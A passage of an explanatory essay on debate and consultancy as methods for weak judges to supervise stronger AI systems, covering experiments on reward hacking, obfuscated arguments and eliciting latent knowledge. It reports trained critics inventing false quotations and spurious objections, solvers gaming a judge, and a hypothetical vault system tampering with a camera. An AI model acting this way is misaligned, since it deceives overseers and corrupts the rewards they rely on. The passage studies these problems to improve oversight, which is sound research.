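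According to the same paper, Wells and colleagues used easier problems in a project at about the same time, and their debater model could solve and judge most of them before training. The paper suggests that this led them to weaken the debater by cutting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Using very hard problems makes such measures unnecessary but brings back Valentine's dilemma, unless the debaters can solve what the judge can't.

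An experimenter can also keep the same problems and limit the judge's reasoning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* allowed the judge only short replies and no private reasoning, so that it would be unlikely to solve the problems alone. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution, another could criticize it, and in some runs the first could then reply. The experimenters tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses.

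The capped judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when the solver could reply to the critic, less so with the criticism alone, and least with only the solution. In preliminary runs with the uncapped judge, a reply had not helped. Training with the capped judge and a reply produced a model with almost the same accuracy as training with the uncapped judge and no reply. We would expect these results if a judge that can't re-solve the problem has to rely more on the debate, but also if the capped judge made more mistakes for the extra round to correct.

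A serious side effect of the cap was that the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A judge can catch a false quotation without doing any mathematics, by checking it against the solution, but it may not check if it has no room to reason. Researchers who cap a judge should therefore measure separately how many problems it can still solve and how many false quotations it can still catch.

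## Checking an answer without being able to find it

A judge who can't solve a problem may still be able to tell whether somebody else has. Suppose the question is whether 2047 is prime, and the judge can multiply but doesn't know how to factor numbers. The judge can't answer alone, but if a debater claims that 23 × 89 = 2047, the judge can check this with one multiplication and conclude that 2047 is not prime.

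Finding those factors takes solving ability, which is how often a person or model produces correct answers. Confirming them takes only checking ability, which is how well someone tells a correct proposed answer from a wrong one. Debate can't make a weak judge good at solving the problem, so under a capability gap it has to produce something the judge can check.

Some correct answers are much harder to check. The number 8191 is prime, so a debater has no pair of factors to show. To rule out every possible divisor, the judge must divide 8191 by each of the 24 primes up to 89. A debater could cite a theorem that any prime divisor of 8191 is one more than a multiple of 26, which leaves only 53 and 79 to try. The judge can manage two divisions, but must also understand why the theorem is true or take it on trust.

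An opponent can make an answer easier to check. If a debater claims that 2047 is prime, the opponent can refute the claim by naming two factors, 23 and 89. If a debater truthfully claims that 8191 is prime and the opponent objects that 90 × 91 = 8191, the judge can multiply, get 8190 and dismiss the objection. If a capable opponent had every reason to name a factor of 8191 but named none that worked, the judge has good grounds to believe that the number is prime. But if the opponent couldn't have factored 2047 either, its failure to factor 8191 is very weak evidence.

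### Five pairs of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a preprint by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, measures solving and checking separately. In its debates, a proposer writes a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, reads it and chooses whether to agree. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The debates are compared with open consultancy, where the proposer has no critic.

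The experimenters used 976 programming problems, where test cases determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows pairs of grids related by an unstated rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

They scored the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge that accepts everything can look accurate when most solutions are right. F1 measures how well a judge applies one label, such as "correct":

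F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the label "correct", a hit is a right solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong one that it accepts, and a miss is a right one that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 61 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 61%. With 61 hits, 39 false alarms and no misses, its F1 for "correct" is 122/161, or 0.76. Its F1 for "incorrect" is zero, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

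The table gives the share of problems that each model solved alone, and the points of macro-F1 that debate added to consultancy.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Difference in solving | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
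| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the last row fell to 7.3 points, which the experimenters consider the safer estimate. Debate therefore added 7 to 16 points for three pairs and produced no detectable gain for the other two.

The difference in solving rates doesn't separate these groups. The pair with the smallest difference gained a lot, while the gpt-oss pair, with almost the same difference on the same problems, gained nothing. Both pairs with large differences gained, but on a different task. Five pairs are too few to rule out that a very large difference helps.

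The critic's advantage over the judge in checking solutions was a better predictor of which pairs gained. The experimenters scored the critic's decisions to agree or disagree by macro-F1, and scored the judge the same way when it saw only the proposed solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that gained. It was slightly worse than the judge for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points ahead for the smaller Qwen pair, so the judge had nothing useful to learn from the critic.

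Every debater was also better at checking solutions than at producing them. Debaters that solved 60% to 74% of the problems correctly classified 76% to 91% of proposed solutions. This difference is real, because a model that endorsed all of its own solutions would be right only as often as it solved the problems. But all five pairs showed it, so it doesn't explain why only three gained.

Gemini 3 Flash could often judge solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. It solved only one puzzle in eight, so it could rarely have reached its verdicts by re-solving the problem. In Elasky and colleagues' later post, its macro-F1 was 0.72 when it saw only the proposed solution and 0.91 after a debate. A critic can point to an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong, and the judge can then check the rule against that grid without knowing the right rule.

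A reader of that post objected that macro-F1 may favour debate because it rewards judges for using both labels about equally. If half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40, though neither can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Consultancy makes judges more agreeable, so it could score lower for that reason alone. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracies. Debate raised accuracy by 10.8 points for the Gemini pair, 10.9 for the Opus pair and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code, so the choice of measure doesn't account for the result.

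The same post also reports results on olympiad-level mathematics, where the benefit is less clear. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution and 0.746 after a debate, so debate only avoided the harm that consultancy caused. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.641 with only the solution and 0.690 after a debate, a much smaller gain than on code.

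### Testing an objection or repeating it

According to the preprint, a second condition for debate to work is that the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to test rather than simply summarizing it. The experimenters reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had done some checking of its own. In the three pairs that gained, judges checked in 91% to 100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For the small Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% to 53%.

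The experimenters warn that five pairs support a hypothesis but don't establish a law. The two pairs without a gain failed both conditions, so the results don't show whether a diligent judge would gain from a poor critic, or a careless judge from a good one.

The successful judges also may not have tested objections very effectively. After a debate, their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but a judge that tested objections well should have caught more of the critic's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepts the critic's verdict without checking it.

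A judge can copy the critic's verdicts successfully only while the critic is trying to be right. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A cooperative critic finds a real error in 30 of the 40 wrong solutions and mistakenly objects to 10 of the right ones. A hostile critic finds the same 30 errors but also objects to every other solution. One judge believes every objection. Another tests each objection, confirming 90% of the real errors and dismissing 80% of the false objections.

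| Correct verdicts out of 100 | Cooperative critic | Hostile critic |
|---|---|---|
| Judge believes every objection | 80 | 40 |
| Judge tests every objection | 85 | 77 |

Testing adds 37 correct verdicts when the critic is hostile but only five when it is cooperative, so an experiment with a cooperative critic might barely show whether the judge does it. The critic in these experiments was free to agree, and one reader complained that the setup was closer to a grader with an assistant than to an adversarial debate. The results are good evidence that a weak judge can use help from a better checker, but they are much weaker evidence about a judge whose critic is trying to win.

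Experimenters could learn more by recording why the judge rejected a solution. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that most studies of scalable oversight score whether the verdict was right, but seldom whether the judge found the actual error. A judge that rejects a wrong proof because of its untidy notation is therefore scored as correct. To address this, they assembled long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and experts either confirmed each solution or marked its errors. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who read model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people without them. That experiment measured something closer to what a supervisor needs, although a summary is much easier to check than a proof.

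### Teaching a judge to use a debate

If some judges fail because they only summarize the debaters, training might help. The project that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to judge debates used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with ten answer choices per question. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong answer, and GPT-4o debaters argued for that answer and the correct one. Training on 500 examples produced the six-point advantage over the blind judge.

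The training also seemed to make the judge benefit from better debaters. The GPT-3.5 judge was most accurate with GPT-4o debaters, less accurate with GPT-4o mini, and least accurate with GPT-3.5. A reader suggested that unfamiliarity alone could produce this ranking, because the judge had learned from GPT-4o's debates and those by the weaker models were less familiar to it. The debaters' persuasiveness ratings followed the same order, which unfamiliarity explains less easily, but the reader remained unsure.

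The same doubt applies to the six points, because the training and test debates came from the same source. The judge might have learned how to weigh arguments in general, or only which of GPT-4o's habits go with a correct answer. A better test would train the judge on debates by weak models and test it on debates by stronger models from another developer. A supervisor would face much the same situation, because nobody can collect training debates from a system before it exists.

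Another approach is to leave less for the judge to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two consultants start with different answers, one of which is correct. At each turn they identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, then the judge reads the exchange and answers.

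The experimenters tested this on three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither side could change its answer. With two answers to choose from, 49.2% is about what guessing would give. The method helped most clearly when the judge was much weaker than the consultants, and the gain reached 27.5 percentage points in some conditions.

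The accompanying theory helps explain how such weak judges could gain so much. It assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree. Ignoring the rare exceptions,

judge accuracy ≈ *T* + *q* × *D*

where *T* is the share of questions on which the consultants agree on the truth, *D* is the share on which they still disagree at the end, and *q* is the judge's accuracy on those. Suppose they agree on the truth for 50% of questions, agree on the wrong answer for 25% and keep disagreeing on the rest. A judge who guesses whenever they disagree scores 62.5%. A perfect judge of disagreements scores 75% and still accepts every error that the consultants share.

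The judge's checking ability thus matters only for the disputes that remain. The method is a sensible way to get correct answers from honest advisers. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* assumes that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledges that dishonest ones would defeat both the method and debate. Two systems that both preferred a false answer could agree on it. The method's success therefore doesn't show that a weak judge can check a stronger system it has reason to distrust.

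Human judges may at least know when they have managed to check a claim. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate judged correctly 61.3% of the time. People were at least 85% confident in only 27.6% of judgments, but 75% of those were correct. A supervisor could act on the confident judgments and send the rest elsewhere, but about a quarter of the judgments acted on would still be wrong.

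### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Developers who use debate to supervise a model would train the model on the judge's verdicts. The model would then have thousands of chances to find what the judge wrongly accepts. If it exploits those mistakes, it is reward hacking, which means raising its score without doing the task better.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether a critic can limit reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to be both solver and critic on contest mathematics, while the Flash Lite judge stayed fixed. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the remainder. If six votes went to the solver, for example, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. For comparison, the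 experimenters trained a solver without a critic, and another whose reward came from the answer key.

Without a critic, the solver learned to get higher and higher rewards from the judge even after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

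Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic. The solver reached 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key. The comparison rests on three training runs without a critic, four with one and one with the answer key. The analysis also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates its certainty. Holding the peak is probably the more important result, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy begins to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

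Reward hacking got worse when the experimenters showed the judge two of the solver's solutions and asked it to choose the better one, so the benefit didn't come from just giving the judge more to compare. In preliminary trials, results with a fixed critic, one that didn't train alongside the solver, were similar to those without a critic, or worse.

Debate gives the model a second way to exploit the judge, through the critic's role. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which swayed the judge whatever their merit, and soon won almost every exchange. Limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. The experimenters expect debate training to teach the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

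In some runs, the critic was told to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same as a critic told to attack. A critic that learns to win will therefore tend to move from the cooperative column of the invented table towards the hostile one. Elasky and colleagues did not train their friendly critics this way, so the judges could safely copy them.

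Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge and got a more troubling result. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The solver can improve even as the judge gets worse, because the solver learns from the difference between its rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a hostile critic drives these rates down to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, so a person who relied on its verdicts would be badly misled. But it still accepts right answers at a rate 30 percentage points higher than wrong ones, so training still rewards the solver for being right.

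In both projects the critic might have failed because it couldn't find the errors, or because it couldn't get the judge to see them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* separates these explanations by training a critic with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The experimenters suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too stubborn. Either way, a critic that can check solutions well isn't enough, because the judge must be able to check what the critic tells it.

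The gap in this experiment was also small. The solver began slightly below the judge's accuracy and ended about nine points above it. Arnesen and colleagues also found that training debaters to win made the judge more accurate, but their debaters could quote a story the judge couldn't see. The newer experiment is better evidence about capability gaps because its judge had the whole problem, though it doesn't show what happens when the solver is far ahead.

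### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic can also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but no known method would find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that this number is prime. It divides the possible divisors up to the square root into a million blocks and claims that no block contains a divisor.

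Exactly one of those million claims is false. The opponent knows this but can't tell which one, so challenging a block at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Repeatedly splitting the range in half, as in the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, doesn't help, because the opponent doesn't know which half contains the false claim. The judge sees a long, orderly argument in which no challenge succeeds, as it would if the number were prime.

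In this example, the opponent could explain the quick test for primes to the judge instead. Many questions may have no such shortcut. In 2020, following the physics debates at OpenAI in which neither side could find the wrong step, Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. The judge can't solve it by distrusting all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them.

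Recchia and colleagues expect this and related problems to get worse as questions get harder. In their example, a debater is asked for the most likely next word in a document. It may recognize the best word from thousands of faint statistical patterns that it can't put into an argument. If another word is easier to defend, the debater has a reason to choose that one. Rewarding whatever the judge can check will then favour easily defended answers over correct ones.

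Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

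In the example, the estimator could give each block a 99.9999% chance of containing no divisor. The prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it can't identify a wrong estimate. But with a million blocks, those estimates imply that one block on average contains a divisor. They therefore don't support the conclusion that the number is prime, and the prover gains nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

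The guarantee requires the two sides to have roughly comparable computing power, since a prover who could secretly factor the number would know which estimates to attack. Both sides must also have learned to play well, and people must judge the smallest claims reliably. To win, an honest prover also needs a stable argument for its claim, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities shift very slightly. The million-block argument is unstable even for a number that is prime, because its conclusion depends on the difference between 99.9999% and certainty. The protocol protects against obfuscated arguments partly by requiring this stability, so an honest prover with no better argument would fail to establish a true claim.

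The experiments with critics don't test this protection. Elasky and colleagues say in their preprint that the theoretical problem doesn't directly apply to their procedure, which has a different structure. Their tasks also favour the critic, since one failing input refutes a program and one mismatched grid refutes a rule. A weak judge can confirm such objections once somebody has found them, as it can with 23 × 89 = 2047.

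## How each gap affects consultancy

In consultancy, the judge hears only one side and has to think of every objection itself. How the consultant can mislead the judge depends on what the judge can see.

When the judge can't see the text, the consultant misleads by choosing which evidence to show. In the space-station example, every quotation was genuine, but the consultant left out that the pilot had already packed. The judge's best defence is to ask about what it hasn't been shown, and to notice if the consultant avoids the question.

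When the judge has the whole problem, the consultant can't hide evidence, so it has to rely on reasoning that the judge can't fault. Akbir Khan, first author of the hidden-story study, gives the example of the square root of 3, which a lone consultant could plausibly argue is rational (a fraction of two whole numbers) or irrational. To argue that it is rational, the consultant might say that 1.7, 1.73 and 1.732 are all fractions, that each is closer to √3 than the one before, and that any number fractions can approach this closely must itself be a fraction. The judge can confirm the first two claims with a little arithmetic. The third is false, but a judge who has never studied limits has no missing fact to ask for, and if it asks for an explanation, the consultant will just give it more argument.

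### Why a trusting judge scores 50%

Let *c* be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes, and *w* the share of incorrect ones. The experimenter assigns each answer half the time, so

judge accuracy = (*c* + (1 − *w*)) / 2 = ½ + (*c* − *w*) / 2

This gives exactly 50% for a judge who believes every consultant (*c* = *w* = 1), none of them, or a random 70%, because the result depends only on the difference between *c* and *w*.

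Re-solving creates such a difference without any help from the consultant. The invented judge from earlier solves a share *s* of the questions alone. If it trusts the consultant on the rest, it agrees with every correct consultant and rejects incorrect ones only on the questions it has solved. Its accuracy is then (1 + *s*)/2, the same as for direct answering. With *s* = 0.6, its accuracy is 80%, although it has learned nothing from the consultant. If incorrect consultants persuade it to abandon a fifth of the answers it had solved, its accuracy drops to 74%, which is worse than with no consultant.

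When the story is hidden from the judge, *s* is close to zero and a trusting judge's accuracy falls to 50%. A judge who can see the problem may score far higher, even if they are just as bad at judging consultants.

### Consultants with a hidden story

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, model judges reached 54% accuracy with consultancy and human judges reached 78%, both well below their scores with debate. By the formula, 54% means the model judge believed correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, compared with 56 points for people. In half of the human sessions, the person could question the consultant. In the other half, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the person only read the transcript. Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy in both versions (*p* = 0.048 and *p* = 0.001).

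More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. When Khan and colleagues let consultants choose among more drafts, those defending incorrect answers improved more than those defending correct ones. The researchers suggest that honesty training had left the models good at defending true answers but poor at defending false ones, so choosing among drafts could improve their false arguments more.

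Some of this decline follows from arithmetic. A consultant that wins 90% of its cases overall must win at least 80% of those in which it is wrong, which limits the judge to 60% accuracy. A consultant that always wins leaves the judge at 50%. Greater persuasiveness imposes no such limit in debate, because two copies of the same debater can't both win. The opposite trends are still informative because accuracy in debate didn't have to rise, but accuracy in consultancy had to fall eventually as consultants won more often, however they argued.

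Michael and colleagues found no clear difference in judges' overall accuracy between human consultants (74%) and GPT-4 (80%). The results differ more when we separate correct consultants from incorrect ones. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4, judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie could infer which answer it had to defend, but when GPT-4 was honest, they could never be quite sure it wasn't lying.

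The human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, more than two human debaters did together, and their sessions ran longer than debates, averaging 4.0 rounds. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the story, also more than in debates, but they were less accurate. Their average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have received for stopping immediately with even odds. Seeing more of a story may not help a judge if someone with a motive has picked the passages.

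The judges' errors fit this account. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts on human consultancies, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found the same failure in 74% of the wrong verdicts with model consultants, and attributed another 14% to judges who went along with a consultant that had offered no plausible evidence. When no contrary evidence appears, the judge can't tell whether none exists or a dishonest consultant is hiding it. Some judges extracted the decisive passage by careful questioning, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder with larger bodies of evidence and more skilful experts.

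A judge who has the whole problem can't make this kind of error. The nearest equivalent is failing to question a bad step. We can therefore learn little from these percentages about why judges believe incorrect consultants across a capability gap.

### Should the consultant choose its answer?

The main objection to the consultancy baseline is that it makes an AI system defend a randomly chosen answer, whereas a supervisor would normally ask the system what it thinks the answer is. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes an alternative in which the consultant picks an answer and argues for it, and the judge states how likely that answer is to be correct. This probability is the consultant's reward during training. After training, the supervisor accepts whatever answer the consultant picks.

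Roger argues that this can work even with a system that has a hidden goal of misleading people. If the best argument for the true answer convinces the judge more than the best argument for the false one, a consultant that pursues the reward must choose the true answer. If the two arguments are equally convincing, a hostile consultant can choose the false answer every time, while a consultant assigned an answer at random is still right half the time. But a supervisor who knew the arguments were equally convincing could also be right half the time by flipping a coin.

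Roger also thinks that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate, for example when the judge reacts erratically. Suppose true arguments average 55 on a scale of persuasiveness and false ones average 45, each with a standard deviation of 30. If the two vary independently, the true argument wins a single debate only about 59% of the time. A consultant that can't predict how the judge will react to a particular argument does best by always defending the truth, so it always picks the right answer. The example assumes that hearing the two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is, which debate's supporters deny.

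Letting the consultant choose its answer has a second advantage, particularly in mathematics. When a result depends on a long calculation, a consultant with an assigned answer takes a risk by calculating honestly, because half the time it will reach the other answer. A consultant free to choose can calculate first and then defend the result, so the judge sees real working instead of a justification made up afterwards.

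Khan objected that we have no reason to expect true arguments to be more convincing when a non-expert hears only one side, as with √3. He thought debate works because the judge can compare both sides. If he is right, open consultancy is least reliable when the capability gap is wide, since a hostile consultant would take every chance to mislead. Roger accepted that debate would probably do better with very capable systems, but thought it was an open empirical question when, and on which tasks, this would start to matter.

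One of the researchers behind the earlier experiments defended the random assignment in a comment on Roger's post. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, and the experiment reveals very little about supervision. Starting both procedures at even odds makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from each. The researcher never meant assigned consultancy for practical use, and thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the system also chooses its answer.

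### What happened when the consultant chose

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison by sorting transcripts they already had. They kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked directly. For what they call open debate, they labelled the debater with the model's preferred answer the protagonist, and the other debater still had to oppose that answer.

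The preferred answer was correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. Judges in open consultancy mostly agreed with the consultant, so their accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong. Judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate than those in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

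On average, open consultancy still did at least as well as open debate. It did better on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, but weaker judges were less accurate with open debate.

The table uses invented rates to show how this can happen. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the system's right answers and catches 10% of its wrong ones. In open debate, it accepts 85% and catches 50%.

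| System's own accuracy | Judge always agrees | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 71% | 70% | 75% |
| 84% | 84% | 81% | 79% |
| 88% | 88% | 85% | 81% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% | 85% |

Debate catches five times as many errors as consultancy in every row, but it is more accurate on average only when the system is right less than 80% of the time. Above that level, debate wrongly rejects more right answers than it catches extra errors. At 99%, agreeing with every answer is much more accurate than either procedure, although it catches no errors.

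As systems improve, deferring to them therefore gives the judge higher average accuracy, but people want oversight for the cases in which the system is wrong. If the judge's verdicts are used as the training reward, deference also rewards the system nearly as much for its mistakes as for its correct answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that open consultancy with a weak judge could amplify a model's mistakes in this way. Rejecting right answers does harm too, so a supervisor whose system makes mostly harmless errors might reasonably prefer the higher average.

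The sorted transcripts also show that judges were about as accurate with open consultants as with assigned ones when the consultant was right, but less accurate with open consultants when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a consultant gets wrong by itself are harder than average, whereas an assigned consultant must often defend a wrong answer to an easy question. A judge that can see the problem may solve an easy question itself and reject the consultant's answer, in which case its score with assigned consultants overstates how often it would catch a strong model's real mistakes.

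None of this tests Roger's proposal, in which the judge is needed only for training. Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' results, Roger said the main open question is whether a system trained to convince does best by defending the answer it believes. Answering that would probably require training models, but these consultants were only following instructions.

### Scoring the reward for truth

The calculator experiment mentioned earlier comes from *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), which rejects judge accuracy as the measure of a protocol. The paper describes a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would beat most protocols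 on accuracy while providing no oversight.

Their replacement, the agent score difference, is

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a system argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that instead. These come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

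This is close to what assigned consultancy measures through *c* − *w*. The new measure is more useful for comparing protocols because it needs no assumption about how often the system would choose to lie. It also makes direct answering a meaningful baseline, in which the judge hears no argument and in effect rewards the system for agreeing with the judge's existing beliefs.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested this on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as a judge that never had a calculator. The advisers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. For the results, they replaced logarithms with a scoring rule that, as they write it, equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so 0 means no reward for truth and 2 is the maximum.

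| Procedure | Reward for truth |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Consultancy did far worse than letting the judge answer alone. The judge could see each problem and usually favoured the right answer, but consultants persuaded it of almost anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute this to the conversation, since a single argument without questions did not do the same damage. The prompts may also have contributed, because only the consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge.

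Khan and colleagues found that model judges that couldn't see the story became more accurate with more rounds of consultancy. On the mathematics problems, judges did no better with four turns than with two. This may be because a question can bring out a hidden passage, while asking about a bad step gives the consultant another chance to defend it. But the experiments also used different models as judges and consultants, which could also explain the difference.

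The calculator probably mattered little. The experimenters asked for wrong answers based on conceptual errors, such as subtracting the wrong quantity, because a system with a calculator would rarely get a sum wrong. A calculator can't show which quantity to subtract. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of the advisers' greater skill than about the effect of unequal access to tools.

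### Comparing debate's margin over consultancy

Debate usually beats consultancy under both kinds of gap, but the margin can reflect help from debate, harm from consultancy, or both. In the study by Khan and colleagues, where the story was hidden from the model judge, consultancy raised the judge's accuracy by 6 points over direct answering and debate raised it by 28. Consultancy did no harm, so the 22-point margin was entirely due to debate helping more. In the mathematics experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, debate beat consultancy by about 1.06 on their scale. Debate improved on direct answering by only about 0.16, and the remaining 0.90 or so was harm that consultancy did to a judge who could have answered alone.

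Even when the story is hidden from the judge, debate's margin over consultancy depends on who is judging. Debate also raised human judges' accuracy by 28 points, but it beat consultancy by only 10 points, because people learned much more from the consultants than model judges did.

A large margin over consultancy is thus weak evidence that debate can close a capability gap. On olympiad mathematics, for example, debate only avoided the harm that consultancy caused to Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss judge. To compare the two designs, experimenters would need to report the judge's accuracy under each procedure relative to direct answering, separately for cases where the adviser was right and cases where it was wrong. They would also need to include wrong answers that the adviser believed, because a judge that catches an assigned lie on an easy problem may still accept a strong model's honest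 mistake on a hard one.

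## Which gap the supervision of superhuman AI will involve

People who supervise superhuman AI could be short of skill, facts or time. Researchers disagree about which shortage will matter most, and the answer affects how much weight each kind of experiment deserves.

### A shortage of skill

Kenton and colleagues expect the gap to be largely one of capability. They reason that if developers keep training models on human feedback, it must stay accurate after the models overtake human experts. They predict that superhuman systems will differ from people in many abilities, including mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Since an experiment should ideally reproduce the gap that supervisors will face, they conclude that researchers shouldn't rely only on hiding a text from the judge.

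The prediction about reasoning is hard to dispute, because a system that reasoned no better than people would hardly count as superhuman. But people may still be able to supervise that reasoning, since they can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found, like the factors of 2047. Factual knowledge also fits the argument poorly, because a supervisor can often use a missing fact as soon as a reliable source supplies it. Kenton and colleagues could accept this, because they object only to studying information gaps on their own.

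If they are right, the experiments that most closely model supervision are those in which a weaker judge sees the whole problem. These experiments leave out the most worrying cases, because they need questions that somebody has already answered. They also usually make the judge decide from a single transcript, whereas a real supervisor could run programs, ask for a different explanation or spend a month with a specialist.

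### Facts that a system doesn't report

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a vault to protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

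The argument that supervisors will lack facts has four premises.

1. A system that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must somehow represent the tampering.
2. People would understand the fact that the diamond is gone, and would reject the plan if they knew it.
3. They can't learn this fact from the video.
4. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the system will report it.

The fourth premise needs the most explanation. Developers could train the system to answer questions about simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. But a system that translates what it has worked out about the vault into human terms would do no better in that training than a second kind, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training contains no such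 cases. If the training answers sometimes contain human mistakes, training even favours the second kind, because it reproduces them.

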